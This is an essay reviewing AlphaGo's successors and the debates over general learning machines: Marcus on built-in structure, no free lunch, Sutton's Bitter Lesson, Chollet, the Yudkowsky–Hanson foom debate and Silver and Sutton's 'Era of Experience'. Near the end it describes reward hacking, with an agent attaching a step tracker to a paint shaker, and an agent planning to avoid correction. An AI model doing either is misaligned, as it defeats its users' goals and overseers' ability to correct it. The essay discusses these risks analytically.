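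Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. The team spread the games over three weeks so that he could look for weaknesses, and paid him extra for each win or draw. This is a tougher test than a short match, but far less thorough than training a program to attack it, as Wang and colleagues did in Go.

Sokota and colleagues also used the same techniques to beat the best previous programs or top human players in each of three other games: a shorter form of Stratego; Hanabi, in which all the players cooperate; and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. But they built a separate program for each game, and they limit their claim to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Their Stratego simulator, written for graphics processors, ran millions of moves per second.

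A fast simulator was also central to a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that the program trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It was trained with a method from the same family as REINFORCE and rewarded only for winning, so it is closer to AlphaGo's 2016 self-play stage than to AlphaGo Zero.

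### The language models of 2026

General-purpose language models are trained in a similar order to AlphaGo Fan. They first learn to predict the next piece of human text, as the policy network learned to predict human moves. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for results, such as correct answers or programs that pass tests.

The leading laboratories publish few details about their newest models, but the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek gave one of the fullest accounts in January 2025. It took a model already trained on text and rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics and programming, without showing it worked solutions at this stage. The model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 16% to more than 70%. Its name, R1-Zero, recalls AlphaGo Zero, but it still started from a model trained on human text.

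DeepSeek's team also tried Monte Carlo tree search, modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but could not scale it up. The number of possible continuations was huge, as Jang also mentions, and the team found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished solutions. R1-Zero instead learned in training to write long chains of reasoning, in which it sometimes checked its work and tried another approach. AlphaGo had explored alternatives in a way its programmers specified.

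By 2026 general-purpose language models had solved well-known open problems in mathematics, which AlphaGo's direct descendants had not done on this scale. Language models had also been used, like AlphaTensor, to find ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. In 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to computer programs and an automatic test scores the results. It found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. That is one more than AlphaTensor's 47, but the new method works in a kind of arithmetic that scientists and engineers use. Dean does not count AlphaEvolve as a descendant of AlphaGo.

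A language model can also work where no exact checker exists. A computer can check a numerical answer or a Lean proof, but people or other models have to judge whether a proof in ordinary prose is right.

Success in mathematics is not evidence of strength at Go. LoGos is the best-documented language model for Go, but its score on a test of choosing moves is only weak evidence that it plays at a professional level.

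## What follows for claims about general learning machines?

AlphaGo and its successors show that one learning method can master Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games with little information about each. They don't show that a learner can start with no assumptions, or that a program that masters Go will learn anything else quickly. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same results, often because one side was talking about a general method and the other about a general system or an efficient learner.

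### Was AlphaGo Zero a blank slate?

In their 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started "tabula rasa", which is Latin for a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, treats the abilities of any mind or machine as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The first three terms are built in. They are algorithms (a), ways of representing the world (r) and knowledge (k). The last term, e, is experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k, and its only algorithm would be a minimal one, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

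Marcus argues that DeepMind's earlier Atari learner came closer to this than AlphaGo Zero did:

| Variable | Atari learner | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| a, algorithms | A learning rule | A learning rule, tree search |
| r, representations | Screen pixels, score, joystick actions | Board, rules of Go, search trees |
| k, knowledge | Nothing about particular games | Symmetries of the Go board |
| e, experience | 200 million frames per game | 4.9 million games in the three-day run |

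Both programs also had convolutional layers, which build in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears.

None of the first three variables is zero for AlphaGo Zero, so it was not a blank slate in this sense. But Silver and colleagues had themselves listed the rules, the shape of the board and the symmetries as knowledge the program was given. They called it a blank slate because it began with random weights and no other knowledge of Go. The two sides agree on nearly all the facts and differ over whether tree search and convolution count against that description.

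The formula has no units, so it gives no way to decide whether tree search is more built-in structure than the rules of Go, or how much either contributed to the program's strength.

Marcus adds that the designers knew Go well. Most of the paper's seventeen authors, including Fan Hui, were familiar with the game. Their expertise may have saved them many failed experiments, but it can't have made the design very specific to Go, because AlphaZero used almost the same design and settings for chess and shogi.

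### The inference from the Atari learner

The comparison with Atari leads to a stronger claim, which has this form:

1. The Atari learner had less built-in structure than AlphaGo.
2. The Atari learner, unaltered, could not have learned to play Go at the highest level.
3. Therefore AlphaGo's strength came partly from its additional built-in structure.

Marcus calls the second premise plausible but has no test of it. He suspects, without giving evidence, that DeepMind tried the Atari learner on Go, failed and did not publish the result. Taken literally, the premise is almost certainly true, because the unaltered program could only have played Go by moving a joystick. A more useful test would give the program the Go board as input and one output for each possible move, then train it for as long as AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's first attempts at pure self-play were unstable, which suggests that the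 program might well fail.

Even if the Atari learner had failed, that alone would not have established the conclusion, because the programs also differed in network size, learning rules and amount of computation.

The component tests are better evidence. They support the conclusion for tree search, which made both AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero far stronger than their raw networks. Other built-in parts, such as the board's symmetries, mattered much less.

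MuZero, which appeared in 2019, is evidence against part of Marcus's argument. He had written that DeepMind would probably need more built-in machinery to handle both board games and Atari than either program had used alone. He also thought it unlikely that DeepMind could remove more human knowledge without losing performance. MuZero's search does not use the rules of the game, yet the program slightly outperformed AlphaZero at Go, so he was wrong about the rules.

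He was partly right about the machinery. MuZero had less built-in knowledge of each game than AlphaZero but more built-in algorithms, because its designers added a learned model and a way to train it. They also kept the tree search and chose different settings for board games and Atari. MuZero therefore shows that a program can learn much of what built-in knowledge (k) and representations (r) had supplied, but it doesn't show that the built-in algorithms (a) could be close to zero.

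Marcus also argues that if researchers keep removing built-in parts and the program still works, they have found what is sufficient for that type of task and can't assume it is sufficient for others. That argument has held up well. He expected AlphaZero's machinery to work for two-player games without chance or hidden information, and to work less well on tasks less like these. AlphaTensor, AlphaProof and Ataraxos all needed substantial redesign, as he would have predicted. But he also expected language understanding to need built-in operations on grammatical trees, and language models now handle language very well without them.

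### What "no free lunch" rules out

Marcus supports his claim that *a* can't be zero with the no free lunch theorem, under which all learning algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose a learner has to predict whether each of three positions, A, B and C, is a win or a loss. There are eight possible sets of answers. Once the learner finds out that A and B are wins, two sets remain, one in which C is a win and one in which C is a loss. If all eight sets were equally likely initially, the chance that C is a win is one half, and no learner can do better than guess at C.

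More data doesn't help the learner predict positions it hasn't seen. If it has seen m of N positions, 2^(N−m) sets of answers are still possible, and any unseen position is a win in exactly half of them. Averaged over those sets, a learner that expects the opposite of every pattern it has seen does as well as one that expects patterns to continue.

A learner therefore needs some assumption about which answers are more likely, for example that similar positions tend to have similar results. This requirement rules out a literal blank slate, and Marcus is right to use the theorem that way. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that people also cite the theorem for a much stronger conclusion, that no general-purpose algorithm can exist.

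The stronger conclusion depends on treating every set of answers as equally likely, and almost all of those sets are noise. The usual measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data x. There are 2^n possible lists of n yes-or-no answers, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than 10 bits shorter than such a list. So fewer than one list in 1,000 can be produced by a program that short.

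Go is one of the rare exceptions. It has roughly 10^170 positions, yet a short program could in principle work out the winner from each one under perfect play by applying the rules and trying every continuation. Nobody could run the program to the end, but its existence means that the full list of answers is highly structured.

A learner that assumes simple answers are more likely than complicated ones can do better than chance on all structured problems without favoring any one type. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* proves this, but the ideal learners it describes are computable only in the limit, so a real program can only approximate them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption that problems are equally likely "misguided" for the real world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems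 people care about share a lot of structure, and that the assumptions of neural networks match this structure well.

The match isn't perfect, as ladders show. A few lines of code can work out whether a ladder succeeds, so the pattern is very simple in Kolmogorov's sense, but ELF OpenGo never fully learned it. The theorem can't predict such failures, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how broadly a particular set of assumptions works.

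### Does the record fit "The Bitter Lesson"?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the fact that computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning can use however much is available. Building in researchers' knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge eventually hinders further progress. Sutton therefore argues that researchers should build in general methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

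Much of the AlphaGo record fits Sutton's argument, because AlphaGo Zero kept search and learning but dropped the calculated features, human games and rollouts. Sutton also lists symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and AlphaZero did well without them.

His account of the earlier history is too simple, though. He writes that efforts to use human knowledge of Go "proved irrelevant, or worse" once programs searched effectively at scale. But Go programs had used tree search for years before AlphaGo without reaching professional level, and the best of them still relied on hand-made patterns. Learned networks finally brought programs to that level, and most of the training time for AlphaGo Fan's networks was spent on human moves.

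There is also little evidence that the hand-made parts limited AlphaGo. AlphaGo Master kept them and still achieved most of the improvement from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. In KataGo, hand-designed features made learning faster.

Sutton could reply that KataGo is a case of knowledge helping in the short term, which he says always happens. Wu had fewer than 30 graphics processors, and Sutton's essay is about what happens when computation becomes far more plentiful. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, because if built-in knowledge still helps after several years, a supporter can say that the plateau has not arrived yet.

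Sutton's essay also doesn't settle how to treat human games. AlphaGo's policy network learned from the moves of KGS players by a completely general procedure, and nobody programmed those moves in as rules. A program can therefore pick up human knowledge from data people produced without going against Sutton's advice.

### Skill and speed of learning

A program can excel at a task because it learns well or because it has practiced an enormous amount. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) shows how large the difference can be with the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes.

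DeepMind compared its Atari learner with a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours. The program trained on *Frostbite* for 924 hours, almost 500 times as long, and scored less than 10% of the tester's level. An improved version later reached 96%, but a similar one still played almost randomly after its first two hours of training. Two researchers each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 20 minutes of practice both had beaten the tester's average of 4,335 points, scoring 7,810 and 6,710.

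Lake and colleagues also point out that a person who can play *Frostbite* can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, finish each level at the last moment or beat a friend by only a few points. The Atari learner would have needed retraining for each of these goals. AlphaGo had the same limitation, since it had learned only to win.

The obvious objection is that people have already seen ice, birds and other video games, while the network began with random weights. Lake and colleagues agree and say this is their point, because a machine that learns like a person must also be able to bring useful knowledge to a new task. They take no firm position on whether people are born with this knowledge or acquire it in infancy.

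Machines can get some prior knowledge from other games. Lake and colleagues describe a program that first learned 13 Atari games by copying expert networks. On some new games, it then needed only one or two million frames to reach scores that had previously taken four or five million. That is still five to nine hours of play, while the researchers found informally that people needed only a few minutes. They doubted that training ordinary networks on more tasks would be enough to close the gap. Language models have since weakened that doubt, because after training on huge amounts of text they can follow many new instructions without retraining.

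The gap between human and machine practice is even wider for AlphaGo. A person who played ten games of Go a day would need 44 years to play as many games as its KGS collection contained, and more than 8,000 years to play the 30 million games used to train its value network.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, turned this observation into a definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills (Chollet, 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). The definition takes into account the range of tasks, how far each one differs from what the system already knows, and the system's prior knowledge and experience. Chollet argues against using games as a test because designers can "buy" skill by writing more knowledge into a program or giving it more training data, which raises its score even if its ability to handle anything new stays the same.

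His extreme example is a lookup table that pairs situations with good responses. Given a new situation, it returns the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could play any video game well, but nobody would call it intelligent.

AlphaGo was not close to being such a table. The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero trained on about six billion positions, out of roughly 10^170 possible ones, and most positions in a new game would not have been among them. Its network had to generalize a great deal within Go. Chollet would call this local generalization, which means handling new examples of a task the program has already practised. The ring attacks on KataGo suggest that even local generalization can fail badly when the new examples are of an unfamiliar type.

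He wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. This supporting claim is now out of date, because AlphaTensor and the use of MuZero in video compression came later. These applications show that the method was more general than it seemed, but each needed its own training, so they don't make it a more efficient learner.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that defining intelligence as the efficient acquisition of skills captures everything people mean by the word, but agrees that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence. The argument about AlphaGo does not depend on the definition, because it only requires that high skill and fast learning are different things.

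### Was the match with Lee Sedol a fair comparison?

Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a program can be unfair. Applied to AlphaGo's match with Lee, they give mixed results:

| Type of fairness | AlphaGo and Lee Sedol |
|---|---|
| Input | Both had the whole position, but AlphaGo also received calculated features |
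| Output | A person placed AlphaGo's stones, which hardly matters in Go |
| Experience | AlphaGo had played far more games |
| Knowledge | Both had learned from other people's games |
| Computation | AlphaGo used 48 TPUs, and no common unit exists for comparing them with a brain |
| Psychology | Only Lee could become tired or nervous |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the wider world hardly matters in Go |

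Canaan and colleagues compare rollouts to giving one player a spare board on which to try out moves, which competitions between people don't allow. But they add that if officials banned everything a computer does differently, they would have to ban calculation, and no program could ever prove anything. They conclude that only a system practically identical to a human being could compete on completely fair terms, and that success in a single game can't establish human-level intelligence.

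The second conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on the first. A comparison needs to be fair only in the respects that matter for the question. A match can show who plays better Go if both sides follow the rules and have the same time on the clock, so this one was informative on that question. A test of who learns Go more efficiently would have to give both sides similar amounts of practice, and AlphaGo would have lost it easily. Even then, success in one game would be little evidence of ability in others. Canaan and colleagues explain that people tend to overlook this because they expect a program to be like a human champion, who could probably also play on a smaller board or learn chess.

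### Can a simple design replace accumulated knowledge?

In October 2017 AlphaGo Zero revived an older debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". Hanson thought this unlikely because broad ability would depend on a vast store of specialised knowledge and tools, which many companies would have to build up over time.

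Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero is evidence against Hanson's view. He notes that it became stronger than its predecessors without using centuries of human Go knowledge, had a simpler design, came from one laboratory and needed only three days to reach a superhuman level. He grants that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but says that even a narrow program should not have improved like this if progress always had to be slow and dependent on specialised content.

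Some of Yudkowsky's premises need correcting. AlphaGo Zero also had a tree search and programmed rules, so his description of it as made "entirely out of neural nets" is wrong. Its three days of training came after years of research, and AlphaGo Master had already made most of the gain while keeping the human knowledge. Master's gain supports one part of his case, because it suggests that design mattered more than accumulated Go knowledge.

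Within about two years of AlphaGo Zero, Facebook's researchers and groups of volunteers had built programs of the same kind. Yudkowsky had thought other groups might be unable to do this because they lacked Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple and powerful tool, like the standard methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. Computer scientists had found many such tools, each better than any person at some things. Broad tasks still required complicated combinations of them, and one more tool was little evidence that this would change. He suggested looking instead at how complex the most capable broad systems turned out to be.

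By that test, language models partly support each side. They perform a wide range of tasks with a fairly simple network design repeated many times, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But they get much of their ability from text that people accumulated over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero had no equivalent. Go could not have settled the question, because its rules are complete and a program can generate all the experience it needs.

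### Learning beyond human data

AlphaGo's lead designer has used its history to argue for the next stage of AI research. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide recent AI into an era of simulation, in which programs such as AlphaZero mastered narrow tasks by practice, and an era of human data, in which language models became broad by learning from text. Their argument runs as follows:

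1. A system that only imitates people can't go far beyond what people already know.
2. AI developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve strong systems.
3. Systems that learn from their own experience can keep producing better data as they improve.
4. Therefore the next large advances will come from systems that learn mainly from experience.

The systems they have in mind would learn continuously over months or years, act in the world through computers and instruments, and receive rewards based on measurable results instead of human opinions. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's sleep and heart rate.

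The AlphaGo record is good evidence for the first and third premises in Go, where a self-taught network soon overtook one of the same design trained on human games. Silver and Sutton also cite AlphaProof, which was trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. In both cases, though, a computer could produce attempts quickly and check the results exactly.

Most experience outside a computer comes much more slowly than simulated games. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had taken a day, as a simple laboratory experiment might, its three-day training run would have lasted more than 13,000 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that drug trials can't be finished overnight, and that earlier programs of this kind did not progress from simulation to open-ended problems. They expect agents that act in the real world, together with better reasoning, to make that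 progress possible. Their agents would have to learn far more from each attempt than AlphaGo Zero did, so the forecast depends on an efficient learner as well as a general method.

Language models give the argument some support. Reinforcement learning has made them much better at mathematics and programming than imitation alone did, but their training still starts with human text.

Silver prefers learning without human knowledge partly for scientific reasons. According to Physics World, he told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that supplying what people already know leaves open AI's deepest question, how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself. A researcher who wants to know what a machine can discover alone has to leave out human games, even if the program becomes weaker or takes longer to train, whereas an engineer who only wants the best Go program has no reason to avoid them if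 they help.

A reply titled *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts the forecast but disputes the plan for choosing rewards. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that combines measurements to suit the user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. In the reply's example, an agent rewarded for steps recorded on a fitness tracker attaches the tracker to a paint shaker. Developers can correct such behaviour while they can notice it and switch the agent off, but a sufficiently capable agent might plan ways to avoid correction.

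AlphaGo's designers did not face this problem, because winning under the rules was exactly what they wanted. They did face a milder version of another problem in the reply, which is that a learned estimate of success can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, as KataGo's estimates were during the ring attacks. The final score exposes such errors in Go, but a system in the real world may have no similar check.

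### Which disagreements remain?

| Disagreement | Kind of generality | What is left of it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AlphaGo Zero was a blank slate | General method, for both DeepMind and Marcus | Almost nothing, once "blank" has a definition |
| Whether tree search is built-in structure or a general method | General method, for both Marcus and Sutton | It can be both, but they still differ about what researchers should build in |
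| Whether AlphaGo was a step towards general intelligence | General method for Hassabis, efficient learner for Lake and colleagues and Chollet | Little, since AlphaGo could be a success at one and a failure at the other |
| Whether beating Lee Sedol showed human-level intelligence | General system and efficient learner, for Canaan and colleagues | Nothing, because a match in one game tests neither |
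| Whether simple designs can replace accumulated knowledge | General method for Yudkowsky, general system for Hanson | Whether a few simple methods are enough for broad ability |
| Whether experience will overtake human data | General system, for Silver and Sutton | Whether the method works with slow experiments and inexact rewards |

The no free lunch theorem applies to general methods too, and the positions in these debates are all compatible with it. Sutton wants to build in search and learning, which already contain assumptions. He cites convolution as an example of how little modern vision systems build in.

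His remaining disagreement with Marcus is a practical one about where the next improvement will come from. To test who is right, researchers would have to train pairs of systems that differ only in their built-in structure, and keep training until neither improves. Wu's comparison of KataGo with and without its game-specific features is the closest anyone has come in Go, but it lasted only about two days.
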